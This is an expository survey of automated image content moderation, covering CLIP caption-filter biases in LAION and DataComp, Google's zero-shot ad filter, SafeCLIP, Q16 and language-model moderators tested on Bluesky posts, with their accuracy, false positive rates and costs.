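*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes why dataset builders use CLIP to filter image-caption pairs. The captions are mostly "alt text", which web pages supply for people who can't see the image. Many pages leave it out, fill it with words like "blank" or write it to attract search engines. LAION-2B's English subset used a CLIP similarity threshold of 0.28, slightly lower than LAION-400M's 0.3. DataComp, another large collection, kept the best-scoring 30% of pairs, which meant a threshold of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one.

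Small differences in a caption can decide whether such a filter keeps an image. Birhane and colleagues scored a well-known photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The correct caption, which called it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, scored 0.28. A false one that described "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the flag scored 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold lies between these scores, so its filter would keep the photograph only with the false caption.

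They attribute this to gender bias in CLIP, which is plausible, but the false caption also mentions the smile and the orange jumpsuit, which are visible in the image and missing from the true caption. Kargi and colleagues found that a wrong detail often raises a text's score, so correct details could do the same. A fairer test would compare "housewife" with "astronaut" in otherwise identical captions. In a second example, an official portrait of Barack Obama scored below 0.3 with a factual caption and above it with a longer one that repeated a conspiracy theory about his birthplace. The researchers chose both examples to make a point, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

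Hong and colleagues applied the 0.243 threshold to 12.8 million image-text pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool and compared how often different kinds of pair passed. The threshold kept 3.84 million pairs, or 30%. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 48% of those with English captions passed. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, so if its overall pass rate was also 30%, only about 20% of the other pairs passed. CLIP learned mainly from English text, so an accurate caption in another language can easily score too low.

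Captions with terms such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other words for groups of people. Captions with the word "person" passed more often if they also contained words for men than if they also contained words for women.

The researchers also used face-analysis software to estimate the gender of the person in each of 11,000 pictures with a single face. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women, and afterwards there were 63.9% more.

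These differences don't prove that CLIP treats the groups unequally. Some websites have better captions than others, and pictures of different groups may come from different sites. The software can also misclassify a face, and a word in a caption is only a rough sign of what the picture shows. Whatever the cause, anyone who trains a model on the filtered collection gets fewer images of some groups.

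A caption filter checks whether a caption matches its image, not whether the image is harmful, so a harmful image with an accurate caption passes. The DataComp team had already applied a separate NSFW filter to the pool, but Hong and colleagues still found large numbers of images from sexually explicit websites among the image-caption pairs that passed both filters.

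## Ways to make such filters steadier, and what they cost

A filter made of a few phrases and a threshold raises false alarms when a phrase is poorly chosen, when no harmless phrase competes with it, or when the threshold doesn't suit it. Better sets of phrases can correct some of these problems with few labelled images. Tuning the query takes from a few dozen to thousands of labelled images. A language model that reads the whole rule can work without labelled images, but it costs far more to run.

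### Google's advertising filter

Google reviews every advertisement before the public sees it, and its advertising policies change often. Luo, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, describe a filter that people can set up for a new policy without training a model. Like CLIP, it relies on a model that places images and texts in one space. Instead of one phrase per rule, it stores many short descriptions on both sides of the rule. Preparing them takes three steps:

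1. People who know the policy write descriptions of what breaks it. A language model suggests more, splits a complicated policy into separate signs, and captions ads that reviewers have already found in violation.
2. For each description, the system retrieves closely related images. A person looks at them and marks the description "in-scope" if it fits the policy and "out-of-scope" if it doesn't.
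3. The system compares the descriptions with ads whose correct label is known. It removes in-scope descriptions that often match harmless ads, and out-of-scope descriptions that often match forbidden ones.

The second step shows people which images the model matches to a phrase before the phrase can block anything. It also supplies harmless labels. If a description seemed right but retrieves harmless pictures, the system keeps it as an out-of-scope description, so the list probably comes to consist of the harmless things that the model is most likely to confuse with a violation. Labels like "child", which OpenAI's researchers had left off their first list, are easier to find this way than by trying to think of them.

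Each new ad then goes through as many as four stages:

1. A program searches for the descriptions nearest to the ad's embedding.
2. If the ad matches more in-scope than out-of-scope descriptions by a set margin, the system flags it. If the out-of-scope matches lead by the same margin, the system clears it.
3. If the ad matches some descriptions but neither side leads by enough, a language model with extra training for this work reviews it.
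4. If the language model is unsure, a person decides.

The system also copies the label of a flagged ad to other images that look like it.

Suppose the marketplace that bans handguns used this method with the ten nearest descriptions and a margin of four. A cordless drill that matched two descriptions of guns and eight of tools would pass. A toy pistol that matched six descriptions of guns and four of toys would go to the language model. One badly worded description changes the count by only one, so it has less effect, much as a bad template has less effect when averaged with others. A description that scores high with every image, like the invented "for sale" query, would match many harmless ads, and the third preparation step should remove it.

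Luo and colleagues compared the method with an existing classifier on tobacco ads, and human reviewers checked the flags. The new method's precision was 90.8%, against 89.1% for the classifier. Of all the tobacco ads that either filter found, the new method found 63.4% and the classifier 48.2%. Only about 12% were found by both filters, which is a good reason to use them together.

The small overlap also suggests that both filters missed many tobacco ads. The new method found only about a quarter of those the classifier caught. If the two filters worked independently, it would have found about a quarter of all the tobacco ads in the collection. Its recall is higher if each filter is good at a different kind of picture, but it can't exceed 63.4%.

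The paper doesn't report a false positive rate, and precision alone isn't enough to calculate one. If the new method's recall were 50%, a precision of 90.8% would mean a false positive rate of about 0.05% in a collection where 1% of the ads show tobacco, and about 5% where half of the ads do. The paper doesn't report the share of ads that show tobacco, or whether the test included the language model's review.

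Google avoids training a new model for each policy, and one search over the descriptions can serve many policies at once. But somebody has to write and check the descriptions, and the third preparation step requires ads with known labels, which a small website that has never moderated anything does not have.

### Lists of phrases that screen images for a chat model

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, aim to stop chat models from describing harmful pictures, using lists of phrases without any search or review stage. LLaVA-1.5, an open chat model that accepts images, refused at most 3.2% of the pictures in each of seven harmful categories. It contains CLIP's image encoder but discards the part of its output that CLIP compares with text. The researchers' method, SafeCLIP, uses that part.

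SafeCLIP stores 40 phrases, five for neutral images and five for each harmful category: pornography, blood, guns, knives, insulting gestures, alcohol and cigarettes. A softmax compares the image with the first phrase from each group, another compares it with the second phrases, and so on. SafeCLIP averages the five results and flags the image if any harmful category gets more than 60%. It then puts an instruction before the user's request, telling the chat model to refuse if the image contains harmful content.

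The researchers compared this with two other defences, ESCO and *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024). ESCO has the chat model check its own answer and, if it seems harmful, write a new one from a description of the image. *LlavaGuard* is a separate image-reading language model trained on images that experts labelled.

| Defence for LLaVA-1.5 | Harmful images refused (%) | False positive rate (%) | Extra time for a harmless image (%) |
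|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCLIP | 66.8 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| ESCO | 52.8 | 10.7 | 24.6 |
| LlavaGuard | 49.1 | 3.4 | 500 |

SafeCLIP has practically the same false positive rate as LlavaGuard, but it is faster and catches more harmful images. It may catch more partly because of the choice of categories. LlavaGuard stopped only 8.2% of the pictures of alcohol, and a filter whose rules allow a glass of wine would also stop few of them.

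If one image in a thousand on a site were harmful, only about 2% of SafeCLIP's refusals would be correct at these rates, no better than the safety checker at its worst. With LLaVA-NeXT, a newer chat model, the false positive rate fell to 1.5%, and about 4% of refusals would be correct.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of phrases and compared the results with those of a small neural network that used the same CLIP embeddings. They trained the network on four-fifths of the images, which included about 13,000 harmful ones. In this test, they assigned every image to one of the eight categories.

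| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Neutral images put in a harmful category (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 phrase per category | 76.4 | 12.8 |
| 2 phrases | 77.7 | 9.5 |
| 5 phrases | 86.4 | 5.8 |
| 10 phrases | 81.1 | 11.6 |
| trained network | 88.7 | 6.8 |

Five phrases per category came close to the trained network and raised fewer false alarms. Going from five to ten phrases doubled the false alarms, which the researchers attribute to noise from the extra phrases. If they chose five because of this test, the method did use labelled images after all, and it may do somewhat worse on new images.

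The phrases look easy to improve. The neutral ones, such as "Common scene photo", don't name harmless objects that resemble a gun or a knife. The longest neutral phrase has 15 words and includes "no inappropriate or questionable material", and CLIP may well treat that negation as its opposite. If the program uses the phrases in their published order, it compares that long phrase with short ones such as "18+ restricted content", and labels of unequal length are hard to compare fairly.

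### Learning the query from labelled images

Q16, the CLIP filter with two learned embeddings, began with written queries. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, wanted to help dataset makers find images that might offend or disturb people. They tried the template "This image is about something ..." with four pairs of labels: good and bad behaviour, praiseworthy and blameworthy, positive and negative, and moral and immoral.

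The test images came from a collection of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from immoral to moral. The query words "positive" and "negative" worked best, making CLIP about as accurate as a conventional network whose last layer had been trained on all the labelled images (roughly 80%). But CLIP was better at recognising acceptable images than inappropriate ones, so a filter using these words would have let many inappropriate images through.

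The researchers then adjusted the embeddings directly instead of looking for better words. The method keeps both of CLIP's encoders fixed and starts from the embeddings of the two written queries. For each labelled image, it computes the softmax share of each embedding, then adjusts both embeddings slightly to give the correct one a larger share. Accuracy rose above 90% with about 60 labelled images. With all 1,506 training images, the best version reached 96.3% accuracy, 95% precision and 97% recall.

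These figures come from an easy test. The researchers left out the 1,267 pictures with middling ratings, so Q16 only had to separate clearly good pictures from clearly bad ones. Most pictures on a website are neither, and Q16 made far more mistakes in Qu and colleagues' later test on hateful content.

Schramowski and colleagues also ran Q16 on ImageNet, where it flagged 40,501 images, or 3% of the total. These included Nazi symbols and a bathtub stained with blood, but the three classes with the most flags were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. Ticks and spiders also appeared often. Few people would ban a photograph of a spider, so the researchers advise dataset makers to look through the flagged images rather than simply delete them.

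Tuning removes the need to find the right words, but it creates other problems. The tuned embeddings no longer correspond to any phrase, so a reader can't inspect them, and they have to be tuned again whenever the rule or the version of CLIP changes. They also pick up whatever patterns are in the labelled images. LAION's classifier was the one that flagged women's faces, even though it learned from far more images than Q16.

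### The same comparison on children's cartoons

*The Potential of Vision-Language Models for Content Moderation of Children's Videos* (Ahmed, Hu and Sukthankar, 2023) compares rewording the queries with training. Its collection has 1,875 ten-second cartoon clips, each labelled malicious or benign. Many of the malicious clips imitate educational cartoons but contain frightening characters, frantic movement or screaming. The program averages CLIP's embeddings of a clip's frames and compares the average with the queries. For the trained version, the researchers kept CLIP fixed and trained one extra layer after its image encoder.

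| Queries | CLIP without training: accuracy (%) | CLIP with a trained layer: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a {class name}. | 62.0 | 78.9 |
| a {class name} cartoon. | 65.6 | 78.1 |
| a photo of a {class name} cartoon. | 67.0 | 77.8 |
| combinations of words for pictures and cartoons | 68.5 | 76.3 |
| the same with features such as "scary" or "friendly" | 67.7 | 75.2 |
| combinations of the word pairs that did best | 67.0 | 80.3 |
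| templates from a dataset of facial expressions | 66.3 | 78.5 |

Mentioning cartoons in the template raised plain CLIP's accuracy by up to 6.5 points, probably because CLIP was trained mostly on photographs and works better on other kinds of images when the text names the kind. The same change lowered the accuracy of ActionCLIP, a version for recognising actions in video, by 1.8 points.

Training the extra layer raised accuracy by 7.5 to 16.9 points, more than any change of wording did. Wording still mattered after training, when the best and worst sets of queries differed by 5.1 points. The best set for plain CLIP was one of the worst after training, so an operator who adds a trained layer should test the queries again. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

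Some of the errors are unrelated to the wording of the queries. CLIP doesn't process audio, so it can't detect screaming, and averaging a video's frames loses most of the information about movement.

### Language models that read the whole rule

An image-reading language model can use a policy with definitions, exceptions and prohibitions, which won't fit in a CLIP query. The moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, is 3,014 words long and Meta's is 26,298, while a CLIP query is limited to about 60.

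Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested such models on Bluesky posts with text and images. The researchers labelled 1,000 randomly chosen posts themselves and judged 2.7% harmful. They gave the general models Bluesky's rules and compared their results with those of Bluesky's own moderation system. They also tested two models built as safety filters: Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, and Shieldstral, which accepts any written policy. The false positive rates here are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 24 harmful posts among 988.

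| Filter | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55 | 67 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 44 | 62 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 42 | 67 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 31 | 58 | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's rules | 9 | 42 | 10.8 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's rules | 16 | 50 | 6.4 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's rules | 7 | 96 | 32.7 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100 | 12 | 0 |

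There were so few harmful posts that finding one more or one fewer changes recall by four points. Even so, the general models found about five times as many harmful posts as Bluesky's system. Their false positive rates are similar to the safety checker's rate on photographs of people, although they had to enforce rules about insults, threats and self-harm as well as nudity. On 1,000 further posts from verified news outlets, universities and other organisations, none of the four general models flagged anything, while Llama Guard 4, applying Meta's rules, flagged 15.3%.

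The better precision is due in large part to the base rate. If one post in a thousand were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 5% of Gemini's flags would be correct.

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Shieldstral* that their model can match or beat much larger filters with fixed rules. On Bluesky, it caught nearly all the harmful posts but also flagged a third of the harmless ones. One likely reason for the false flags is that the test asked it ten questions about each post, one for each kind of harm, and one yes was enough to flag the post. The safety checker's 17 concepts give it more chances to make a mistake in the same way.

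Performance also depends on the test images. *SafeVision* (2025) compares several image-reading filters on its own collection:

| Filter | Safe images labelled unsafe (%) | Unsafe images labelled safe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.6 | 7.4 |
| LlavaGuard | 12.6 | 18.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23.0 | 67.8 |
| SafeVision | 2.0 | 10.7 |

Harmless images that closely resemble forbidden ones are the hardest to classify. *SafetyPairs* (2025) tested models on pairs of images, one unsafe and the other made safe by a small edit. The models failed to recognise many of the harmless versions, although the instruction contained everything they needed to classify them.

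### Whether their answers shift with the wording

Language models are sensitive to wording too. Qu and colleagues tried three instructions with GPT-4V on their collection of about 10,000 images. The model's F1 score was 0.61 when they asked only whether an image was safe or unsafe. Adding definitions of the forbidden content raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition of "unsafe" raised it to 0.71. They settled on a majority vote over all three instructions, which triples the number of questions for each image.

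More detail helps these models, whereas CLIP often does worse with long text. In the Bluesky test, Majumdar and colleagues first gave the models only the 242 words that define the labels, and the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Changing the amount of policy text changed only 4% to 5% of a model's answers, but the models flagged only 3% to 5% of the random posts under the full policy, so the number of changed answers can be as large as the number of flagged posts.

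An overall score can hide such changes. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that different layouts of a policy prompt gave similar overall results but contradictory answers on the same items, especially in disputed categories such as illegal goods. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor edits to a policy's wording can change decisions about unchanged content. It proposes keeping a store of decided cases and relabelling them when the policy changes, which means labelled examples are needed again.

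A filter should change its answer when the rule itself changes, but many models don't. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 265 images with an average of about 7.5 sets of rules each. One set might allow nudity in medical teaching, for example, while another forbids it everywhere. The paper tested models on pairs of rule sets that require opposite answers for the same image, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both answers right. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%.

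| Model | Accuracy (%) | Opposite-answer pairs correct (%) | Time per image (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 | 278 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 4.5 | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 | 1,066 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 | 1,038 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 | 5,964 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, larger version | 78.1 | 72.1 | 164 |

People were 89% accurate. ShieldGemma 2, a small image filter that Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) at Google trained partly on difficult synthetic images, hardly reacted to the rules, and neither did Llama Guard 4. Both treated pictures that looked dangerous as dangerous, whatever the policy allowed.

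Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on images paired with one rule that allows the picture and one that forbids it. Training required 6,816 examples, and the model's F1 score was 86.8% on rules like those in its training but only 67.0% on unfamiliar ones. Of the filters they tested, it did best on the edited images from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), in which, for example, a weapon becomes a camera. It scored 61.7%, compared with 27.5% for ShieldGemma 2.

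### The price of checking every image

SafeCLIP's comparison takes about 0.35 milliseconds once the chat model has encoded the image. In Qu and colleagues' test, GPT-4V took 50 minutes and cost about $20 for 1,000 images. At that rate, a million images would cost about $20,000.

Prices have fallen since, but long policies, which add text to every request, have offset part of the drop. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to run Gemini 3.5 Flash on their 4,000 posts, or about $12,000 per million. Gemma 4, which anyone can run on their own hardware, processed 49 posts a minute with the full policy, so a million posts would take one high-end graphics processor about two weeks. Replacing the detailed rules with examples of earlier decisions made Gemini 2.7 times as expensive and no more accurate.

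Human reviewers cost more than AI models. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professional reviewers on 1,500 social media videos that advertisers might want to avoid. The reviewers cost $974 and had a precision of 98% and a recall of 97%. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $56, with a precision of 84% and a recall of 98%, and GPT-4o cost $419, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 83%. More than half of the videos were risky, and precision would be lower where fewer are. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 23% of the harmless videos. Some mistakes came from single words, as might happen with CLIP. Two models mistook a video about a lawn-care company, titled "grass dealer", for one about drugs.

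An operator can cut costs by using a cheap filter to select images for the language model, as Google does with its unclear cases. In the earlier example of a million images, 1,000 of them bad, suppose the safety checker catches 900 of the bad ones and flags 11,200 harmless images. Sending only the flagged images to Gemini 3.5 Flash would cost about $150 instead of $12,000.

If Gemini caught 67% of the bad images and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones, as it did on Bluesky, about 80% of the final flags would be correct. But the first filter has already wrongly flagged the harmless images that reach Gemini, so they are probably harder than average. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless images in Qu and colleagues' test on hateful content. At that rate, about 11% of the final flags would be correct. In both cases the two filters together would find about 600 of the 1,000 bad images,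 because the language model checks only the images the first filter flags and wrongly clears some of the bad ones.
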